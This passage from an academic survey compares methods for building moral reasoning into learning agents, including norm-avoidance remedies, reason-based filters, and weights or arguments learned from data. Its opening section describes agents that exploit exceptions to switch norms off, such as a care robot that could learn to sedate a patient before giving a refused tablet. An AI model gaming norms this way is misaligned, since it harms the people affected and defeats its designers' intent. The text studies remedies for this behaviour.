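Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The agent satisfies the letter of a norm while defeating its purpose, for instance by bringing about an exception. People do this too, as when dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owners could go outside to walk their dogs. In an earlier experiment by Neufeld and colleagues, a "vegan" Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, except to protect itself when it is next to an orange one. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. More seriously, if incapacity cancels a refusal, a care robot may learn that the easiest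 time to give an unwanted tablet is just after a sedative.

A count of violations does not detect this, because there is no violation to count. Alcaraz's remedies require the agent to learn more numbers. One estimates whether an action will lead to a norm being switched off, and another whether the agent will then act against that norm. The agent is responsible for switching a norm off if it had an action available that made this less likely. Alcaraz compares three orders of priority:

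- *Lex* puts avoiding violations first, then not acting against norms that the agent itself switched off, then reward.
- *Lex-C* adds two steps before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and then complying even with norms that somebody else switched off.
- *Lex-O* is like Lex-C, but excuses an agent that switched a norm off on the way to another legitimate goal.

Alcaraz tried them on six small decision problems with no element of chance:

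| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked, with no other route | use the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The road is blocked, but there is a longer route | take the longer route | no | no | yes | yes |
| Using too little shared energy unlocks the right to buy more | use the proper amount | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sharing energy with neighbours unlocks the same right | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
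| A tram may speed if it is late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A tram waits at a busy stop to serve more people | wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O gets all six cases right, Lex-C five, Lex four and the reward-only agent one. The cases follow from Alcaraz's definition of norm avoidance, so they test whether the methods implement the definition more than whether it is right.

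The fourth case is debatable, as Alcaraz acknowledges, and its medical counterpart is uncomfortable. Suppose the patient needs a sedative for a painful procedure. Sedation is a legitimate goal, but it also removes the patient's capacity to refuse the tablet. By the logic of the fourth case, Lex-O sedates the patient and then gives the tablet, while Lex-C sedates the patient but doesn't give the tablet. Most people would probably prefer Lex-C here. The exception could also be redrafted so that the norm lapses only if the patient lacked capacity when first offered the tablet. Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting can be a general solution, because designers have often overlooked flaws of this kind.

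### Filtering actions by reasons

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a filter that operates before the agent acts. The filter is based on John Horty's account of reasons, in which a reason is a default rule that leads from a fact to an obligation, and some rules have priority over others. These rules work much like the ranked defeasible rules of ASPIC+, although the filter does not build a Dung graph.

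Their example is a robot that delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water, and the robot can knock someone off the bridge if it tries to pass. It has two rules:

- δ₁: someone is on the bridge ⇒ wait
- δ₂: someone is drowning ⇒ rescue them

At each step, the program finds the rules whose conditions hold. If any next moves fit all of those rules' obligations, it removes the other moves, and the agent picks the most rewarding of those left. If someone on the bridge is blocking the way to someone in the water, no move fits both rules. With δ₂ ranked above δ₁, the robot goes to the rescue. Without a ranking, there are two acceptable sets of rules, {δ₁} and {δ₂}, just as G and R gave two preferred extensions. The program picks one set at random.

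The robot then learns from criticism. If it waited, a *moral judge* (a person, or a program standing in for one) can object, "you should have rescued them, because they were drowning". The robot adds the rule δ₂ if it is missing and ranks δ₂ above the rules it followed. People naturally criticise one another this way, so the judge needs no training in scoring behaviour.

Baum and colleagues prefer this to moral rewards for three reasons. Using rewards means assuming that moral quality is a quantity. The designer must also work out how to combine moral and practical rewards. And an agent that acts on estimated totals cannot cite an explicit justification for its actions. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds that rewards for outcomes suit consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong,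 and that philosophers dispute whether every moral theory can be restated in consequentialist terms. The designer also loses direct control over conflicts, because whether the robot pushes one person into the water to save several depends on how the expected rewards add up.

The objection about justification applies only partly to AJAR, because its active arguments explain each reward but not the agent's choice, which depends on a sum of expected future rewards. The objection about combining moral and practical rewards applies fully, because AJAR's aggregation function combines them. This second objection mostly does not apply to Neufeld's learner, which still counts violations but never adds them to rewards. Dargasz instead objects that the fixed rules in Neufeld's approach commit the designer to a rule-based moral theory. But a ranking of default rules seems to involve a similar commitment,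 even if a judge teaches it case by case.

A filter suits prohibitions better than goals. An agent forbidden to push anyone off the bridge has several other moves open, but rescuing someone takes a sequence of well-chosen moves. Dargasz therefore uses a filter for moral constraints and trains a separate policy for each moral goal, and has built a prototype of this design in simulated bridge worlds. The rescue policy can still receive a reward of 1 for each rescue, but this reward is never weighed against the reward for delivering parcels or against other obligations, because the ranking of reasons determines which policy the agent follows.

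The ranking is also a weakness because it ignores how likely the person is to fall from the bridge and how long the swimmer can last, though Dargasz notes that both affect people's intuitions. And the filter finds a conflict only when no single next move fits every obligation. Alcaraz makes the related criticism that an earlier filter by Neufeld and colleagues may permit a move that makes a violation unavoidable later. For example, a care robot might accept a harmless errand at 11:55 that keeps it from delivering insulin at noon.

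Baum and colleagues leave the problem of inconsistent feedback to future work, but their update rule can go wrong even when the judge is consistent. Suppose the care robot leaves a distressed patient to deliver tablets next door, and obeys a fire-safety rule by keeping the corridor clear on the way. The judge objects that it should have stayed, because the patient was distressed. The robot now ranks comforting patients above delivering tablets, as intended, but also above keeping the corridor clear, because it was following that rule too.

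Later, the robot finds a distressed patient in the corridor, stays, and blocks the way. When the judge corrects it again, it adds the opposite ranking without deleting the first, so each rule now defeats the other and the robot follows neither. Ranking the new rule only above rules that conflicted with it would prevent this.

### Learning from rewards that jump

When an argument becomes active, the grounded extension can change all at once, and AJAR's reward jumps with it. This might seem to rule out learning by small adjustments. But a reinforcement learner adjusts its own estimates, not the reward. In Q-learning, which π-NoCCHIO uses, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′, and makes the update

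Q(s, a) := Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) – Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The update uses only the value of the reward r that the agent has just received, not how r would have changed if the action had been slightly different, so the reward function doesn't have to be differentiable. With α = 0.05, an estimate of 0 and a final reward of 1, the new estimate is 0.05 whether the reward came from a smooth formula or a graph of arguments.

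Methods that adjust a policy directly can also work when the reward jumps from one choice to another. If the robot overrides refusals 49% of the time instead of 50%, its average reward changes only a little.

Jumps can still make learning slower or less reliable. Chaput considers a judge that approves only if a building uses no more than 10% above the average. A building that cuts its excess from 20% to 12% gets the same reward as before, so nothing in the reward indicates that it should continue. Chaput calls this shortage of distinct reward levels a lack of "gradient". Separate arguments for exceeding the average by 10%, 20% and 30% would add intermediate levels. With the basic formula, though, these cons affect the score only if some pro is active, because with no pros the score is 0 whether there is one con or three.

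A second difficulty arises when the agent cannot observe where the jump is. Alcaraz's taxi lost its two points in the first experiment for this reason. An exemption let taxis stop on the road once morning ended, but the taxi observed the time only in blocks of five steps, so it could not tell that the exemption was about to start and stepped back instead of collecting its passenger. AJAR may have the same problem on a larger scale, because its judges can compare a building with the whole neighbourhood while the building observes much less. The same action in what looks like the same situation can then earn different rewards, and the agent learns only their average.

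Neural networks add another risk because they tend to smooth out abrupt changes. If a refusal counts only above a certain level of reluctance, a network may treat a patient just above that level much like one just below it.

Chaput suggests using weighted arguments to soften the jumps, so that a near miss would earn more than a complete failure. This seems right for energy use, where 12% over the average is better than 20%, but less clearly right for consent. A robot that earned partial credit for almost persuading a patient could learn to keep pressing after the patient has already given an answer.

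## Learning weights, value orders and arguments from data

The judges and filters in the last section teach an agent how to act, but they first need arguments, weights and value rankings. A program can learn some of these from examples. Given the argument graph and a record of correct decisions, it can estimate the weights. Given the arguments a person accepts, it can infer how that person might rank the values. Learning the arguments and attacks is more ambitious, because the program must also learn what counts as a reason.

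### Weights from a record of verdicts

In 2024 Alcaraz and colleagues tried to learn weights for what philosophers call the weighing-reasons model. Each reason counts for or against an option and has a weight. Other facts are not reasons themselves but change the weight of a reason. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it. In the simplest version, which adds and subtracts, a reason's final weight is

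max(0, default weight + amplifiers – attenuators)

or 0 if any undercutter with a positive weight applies. An option's total is the weight of the reasons for it minus the weight of the reasons against it. The options with the highest total are permissible. If only one has the highest total, it is required.

In one example, you have promised your mother that you will eat a piece of cake, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. You can eat the cake or give it to your niece.

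| Reason | Weight |
|---|---|
| You promised to eat it | 2 for eating |
| You would enjoy it | 2 for eating |
| Your niece is hungry | 3 for giving |
| She would enjoy it | 2 for giving |
| She stole a toy today | 3 against giving |

Eating gets 4 and giving gets 5 – 3 = 2, so you should eat the cake. You then learn that your niece sincerely regrets the theft, which is an attenuator of weight 2 and reduces the last reason from 3 to 1. You also learn that your mother releases you from the promise, which undercuts the first reason. Eating now gets 2 and giving gets 4. Either fact alone would have produced a tie.

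In the care robot example, a finding of incapacity would undercut the refusal, removing all its weight, while mild confusion might reduce its weight. The quadratic energy model, by contrast, left an invalid refusal with half its strength.

To learn the weights, the program receives the graph and a set of cases with their permissible options. It uses a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection and random variation:

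1. Start with ten lists of weights, with every weight set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. Score each list by the number of training cases it gets right.
3. Keep the better lists and replace 40% of the population with offspring, each of which joins the first part of one parent to the last part of another.
4. Give one weight in each offspring a new random value.
5. Repeat for 100 generations, or until a list gets every case right.

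### How much the weights contribute

Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They generated random graphs with random weights, drew 500 cases from each, and used the model to calculate which of five options were permissible. They trained the algorithm on 200 cases and tested it on the other 300. With 50 considerations in the graph, it got about 90% of the test cases right, and with 100 it stayed above 80%.

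Much of this accuracy comes from the graph. When the researchers skipped the training and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5, the additive version still got 62% right, and three versions that use multiplication got 69% to 73%. Trained weights got 90% to 95%, so by these figures learning added 22 to 28 percentage points. (The paper puts it at 30 to 40.)

Accuracy also stayed above 90% when the researchers gave each training case a 40% chance of having its verdict replaced with a random one. This suggests that the algorithm can tolerate careless mistakes, which are roughly random, but it is little evidence about how the algorithm handles a consistent bias. If the staff of a ward override patients' refusals whenever they are busy, the algorithm will learn a low weight for autonomy and still predict their decisions very well.

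The same model produced the verdicts and learned from them, so the experiments show that the search can find a pattern of this kind where one exists, but not that human moral judgments follow it. The algorithm also received the structure of the graph, including which facts matter and whether each one is a reason, an attenuator or an undercutter. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest asking professional ethicists for this information, and say the framework is not ready for real applications.

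Different weights can produce the same verdicts, so predicting the verdicts correctly does not establish the weights. In the additive version, doubling every weight leaves every verdict unchanged. An undercutter's weight hardly matters, since any positive weight cancels its target. A hospital that finds a learned weight of 4 for refusals has therefore not measured the importance of autonomy.

GenEth, an older system that Alcaraz and colleagues treat as the closest to theirs, learns a principle instead of weights. Experts list the ethically relevant features, score each action on them, usually from –2 to 2, and judge some sample dilemmas. A program then derives a general principle about which features matter more. People can read the principle, but the method needs consistent judgments, whereas the genetic algorithm tolerates contradictory ones.

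### Why strengths have gradients and extensions do not

A genetic algorithm needs only a score for each candidate. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, uses the derivative of the error with respect to each parameter to determine the direction and size of the next adjustment.

Take the care robot under quadratic energy, with 0.5 as the base score of "give", 0.7 as the strength of the risk to health, and x as the base score of the refusal. As long as the refusal outweighs the risk,

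strength of "give" = 0.5 / (1 + E²), where E = 0.7 – x

derivative with respect to x = E / (1 + E²)²

At x = 0.9 the strength is 0.481 and the derivative is –0.2 / 1.04² = –0.185. Raising the refusal's score by 0.01 therefore lowers the strength of "give" by about 0.002.

Suppose a clinician says that the robot should have given the medication. The program can define its error as (strength – 1)². By the chain rule, the derivative of the error with respect to x is 2 × (0.481 – 1) × (–0.185) = 0.192. With a step size of 0.5, the program subtracts half of this from x. This lowers x from 0.9 to 0.804 and raises the strength of "give" to 0.495.

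An accepted set gives gradient descent no comparable guidance. Suppose a framework accepts G if the refusal's weight is below 0.7 and rejects it otherwise. Lowering the weight from 0.9 to 0.89 doesn't change the verdict, so the derivative is 0 and gradient descent leaves the weight as it is. At 0.7 the verdict jumps, and there is no derivative. The reinforcement learners in the last section could cope with such jumps because they adjusted their own estimates of the reward, but here the program has to adjust the graph.

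A smooth formula can still be hard to train. In the example, each further step roughly halves the gap between the refusal and the risk, so x approaches 0.7 but never passes it. Quadratic energy squares the imbalance, and the derivative vanishes as the two sides become equal. The robot ends up with a tie, although the clinician's verdict was clear. Under DF-QuAD the derivative is –0.5 throughout, and a single step of the same size takes x from 0.9 to 0.6 and "give" from 0.40 to 0.55. Quadratic energy satisfied all twelve axioms in the section on graded strength and DF-QuAD did not, but DF-QuAD learns faster here. (With quadratic energy, a larger step size would get past the tie, as would training the base scores of the actions too.)

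Cycles are another obstacle because strengths in a graph with cycles are not necessarily differentiable (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*).

### Past cases as arguments

Gould and Toni (2025), in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, train a bipolar framework by gradient descent. Every training case becomes an argument for its own label, supporting cases with the same label and attacking the others. The model also has one argument for each possible label, and it gives a new case the label whose argument is strongest. Training adjusts the weight of each case feature, and these weights determine the base scores and the strength of the links. For a care robot, the cases could be past refusals, each serving as an argument for the clinicians' decision at the time.

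The comparison was with a neural network that had no hidden layers, about the simplest kind there is.

| Task | Argumentation model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous or edible mushrooms | 98% | 99% |
| Grade of brain tumour | 86% | 85% |
| Malignant or benign breast tumour | 95% | 98% |
| Species of iris | 97% | 97% |

An earlier version without learned numbers scored only 48% and 67% on the first two tasks, so the training clearly helps. But the trained model's scores are the best that Gould and Toni observed, and many runs failed. The model typically starts by giving every case the same label and can get stuck there. It learned from 79% of the starting points for the irises, 16% for the breast tumours and 11% for the brain tumours. None of the tasks involved moral decisions, where the labels themselves would be in dispute.

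The explanations could also become unwieldy, because the 364 training cases in the tumour experiments can have up to 66,066 links between them. *Learning Gradual Argumentation Frameworks using Genetic Algorithms* (2021) aims instead for sparse graphs, which people can interpret more easily. A genetic algorithm is better suited to choosing links than small adjustments are, because each link is either in the graph or not.

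### Whether the strengths determine the weights

The inverse problem is to find base scores that would produce a given set of strengths, or a given ranking of the arguments.

Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, start with a ranking of arguments and search for base scores that would produce it. Their program picks a target strength for each argument, then adjusts one base score at a time by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. Some semantics make certain rankings impossible. In one they examine, an argument without attackers always ends with strength 1 and any argument it attacks ends with strength 0, so no base scores can rank the attacked argument above its attacker.

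Libman, Oren and Yun (2024), in *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory*, prove that a family of semantics avoids this problem. It includes the weighted h-categoriser and the quality and cardinality formulas. For these, some base scores produce any desired ranking, and the strengths determine the base scores. With the weighted h-categoriser, one can see why by rearranging the formula:

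base score = strength × (1 + total strength of attackers)

If G and R attack each other and have strengths of 0.4 and 0.6, their base scores must be 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 and 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84. Some pairs of strengths are impossible. For both strengths to be 0.8, each base score would have to be 1.44, but the maximum is 1.

Under DF-QuAD, if an established finding of incapacity attacks the refusal with a strength of 1, the refusal's final strength is 0 whatever its base score was. Cases of patients without capacity then cannot be used to learn how much a valid refusal should count.

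Clinicians are more likely to supply decisions than argument strengths, and a decision gives the program much less information. For example, a decision to withhold the medication is consistent with strengths of 0.9 for the refusal and 0.7 for the risk, but also with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4.

Kampik and colleagues use the inverse problem to help people contest a decision. They look for small changes to the base scores that would produce the ranking a user wants. The care robot would have given the medication if the refusal's base score had been just under 0.7, or the risk's just over 0.9. A clinician can then ask whether either change is justified.

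One study tested a gradient search for putting the arguments in a graph's last layer into a given order. The test used the DF-QuAD semantics and 400 random graphs, each with 59 to 104 arguments arranged in layers.

| Base scores the program may change | Share of graphs solved |
|---|---|
| all | 99–100% |
| middle layers only | 24–87% |
| first layer only | 0–3% |

The result in the first row is easy to achieve, because a program that may change everything can give the final arguments the required scores and set all the others to 0. A care robot corrected in this way would give the medication because "give" has a high base score, regardless of the patient's condition. A designer should therefore hold the scores of the actions constant and let the program change only the reasons, which is harder. If the search then fails, a solution may still exist, since gradient descent can stop at a point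 where no small change helps.

### Value orders from accepted arguments

A program can narrow down the possible value orders by elimination, even though they have no gradient. The method of Bench-Capon and colleagues starts from the complete set of arguments that a person accepts. It searches for orders under which no accepted argument defeats another and at least one accepted argument defeats each rejected one.

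Suppose a patient refuses medication that also causes nausea. The argument from nausea, N, promotes non-maleficence, and G is in mutual conflict with both R and N. A nurse accepts R and N, so at least one of them must defeat G. The nurse therefore ranks autonomy or non-maleficence above beneficence, which leaves four of the six possible orders. The next patient refuses medication that has no side effects, and the nurse accepts G. Beneficence must then rank above autonomy, and the only order that fits both cases is non-maleficence first, then beneficence, then autonomy.

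If the nurse had accepted G in the first case, beneficence would have to rank first, but two value orders would still be possible. R and N do not attack each other, so more cases of this kind would never show whether the nurse ranks autonomy above non-maleficence.

A program can build a fitting order from the top down. It may place a value next if two conditions hold:

1. Accepted arguments with that value attack only those accepted arguments whose values it has already placed.
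2. Every rejected argument with that value has an accepted attacker whose value is the same or already placed.

If no remaining value qualifies, no order fits. (The algorithm that Bench-Capon and colleagues print does not always record the ranking that the second condition requires, so its answer can allow orders that do not fit.)

Real decisions may well be inconsistent with every order. If the same nurse later respects a refusal of a vitamin tablet, autonomy has to rank both above and below beneficence. The nurse may be taking the stakes into account, which a value order cannot represent. With four values, a program could test all 24 orders and choose the one that contradicts the fewest decisions, but it would treat a sensible distinction as an error.

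The method also requires data on which arguments the person accepts, and an action alone provides less information than that. For example, a nurse who gives the medication may rank beneficence first, or may believe that the patient lacks capacity.

People may not already have a settled ranking of values. Bench-Capon and colleagues follow Searle in thinking that preferences usually emerge from deliberation, and they design a dialogue that records preferences as they emerge. One side lists the arguments it wants to accept, and the other raises an attacker that nothing on the list defeats. The first side commits to as little as possible in its reply, so it adds another argument if it can and declares a preference between values only if it can't. In the insulin case, someone who thinks Hal was justified has to answer the objection that he infringed Carla's property rights. Adding the argument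 about compensation is enough, because it defeats the objection under any ranking. If they don't want Hal to pay, they have to rank life above property.

### Arguments from examples

Alcaraz's thesis presents ARIA, a method that also learns the attacks. The data are a table of situations, each with a yes-or-no decision. The decision and every possible fact, such as "the pedestrians were crossing legally", become arguments. For a given situation, ARIA keeps only the fact arguments that hold, along with the decision, and outputs "yes" if the decision is in the grounded extension. One extra argument always attacks the decision, so a fact can support the decision by attacking that argument.

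ARIA starts with a graph containing only the decision and adds one attack at a time. It ranks graphs by how few errors they make on the training data and breaks ties by choosing the graph with fewer attacks. Alcaraz compared it with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier whose decisions are harder to explain. Each number is an average over ten runs.

| Dataset | SVM | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
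| Congressional votes | 95.6% | 95.7% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Iris | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5% | 94.3% |

ARIA has a higher average than the SVM (91.5% against 89.5%) only because the SVM did so badly on the heart disease dataset. On the other five datasets, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%.

For a moral example, Alcaraz used 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom an autonomous car should spare in an accident. ARIA predicted 98.4% of the test decisions. There is no SVM figure for comparison. In one scenario, the car can spare two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. The learned graph produces the decision to spare the two, because they are crossing legally and the number of children is the same either way.

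A variant of ARIA that also learns supports had the same accuracy on the same test cases, but its graph implies a different principle. In the original graph, a difference in the number of children could have changed the decision. In the variant's graph, nothing can outweigh the fact that the people spared were crossing legally. Two hundred cases were evidently too few to decide between these principles, and an engineer who looked only at accuracy would not notice the difference. The data also record only whether one outcome spares more, fewer or the same number of people, so sparing one person fewer looks the same as sparing twenty fewer.

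A learned attack may also reflect a habit rather than a reason. If night staff override more refusals, ARIA could learn that "it is night" attacks the argument for respecting a refusal. Some reasons also don't appear in a record of behaviour. In a review of methods for learning norms, Alcaraz notes that a program that only observes may miss a prohibition if everyone complies with it.

Assumption-based argumentation would make learned exceptions easier to read. From records in which staff respect refusals unless the patient lacks capacity, a program could learn the rule "withhold ← refused, k", where k is the assumption that the patient has capacity. A later exception could have its own assumption. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* gives assumptions numerical strengths, which a program might train with gradient methods. Its experiments test whether the strengths converge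 on synthetic frameworks and don't cover learning them.

### Arguments from language models

ARIA needs a table of facts, but much moral reasoning exists only as text. A language model would first have to extract the arguments from that text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) combines such extraction with a quantitative bipolar framework to reason about debates.

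A language model can make mistakes in the arguments, the links or the scores, and these do not all do the same damage. Take the care robot example with the risk of contagion, where quadratic energy favours giving the medication. Suppose a language model builds the graph from a nurse's notes and makes one mistake:

| Mistake | Strength of "give" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.519 |
| scores the contagion 0.1 instead of 0.4 | 0.495 |
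| leaves out the contagion | 0.481 |
| treats the contagion as a reason against giving | 0.368 |
| enters the refusal twice, in different words | 0.336 |

Each of these mistakes reverses the decision, but the last two move the strength much further than the wrong score does.

Training on clinicians' verdicts could correct the wrong score, but it could also hide the other mistakes. If the model often enters refusals twice, training will tend to lower their base scores until the total is about right, and a refusal that appears only once will then count for too little. A hospital would do better to have people check the arguments and links in a sample of cases before training any numbers.
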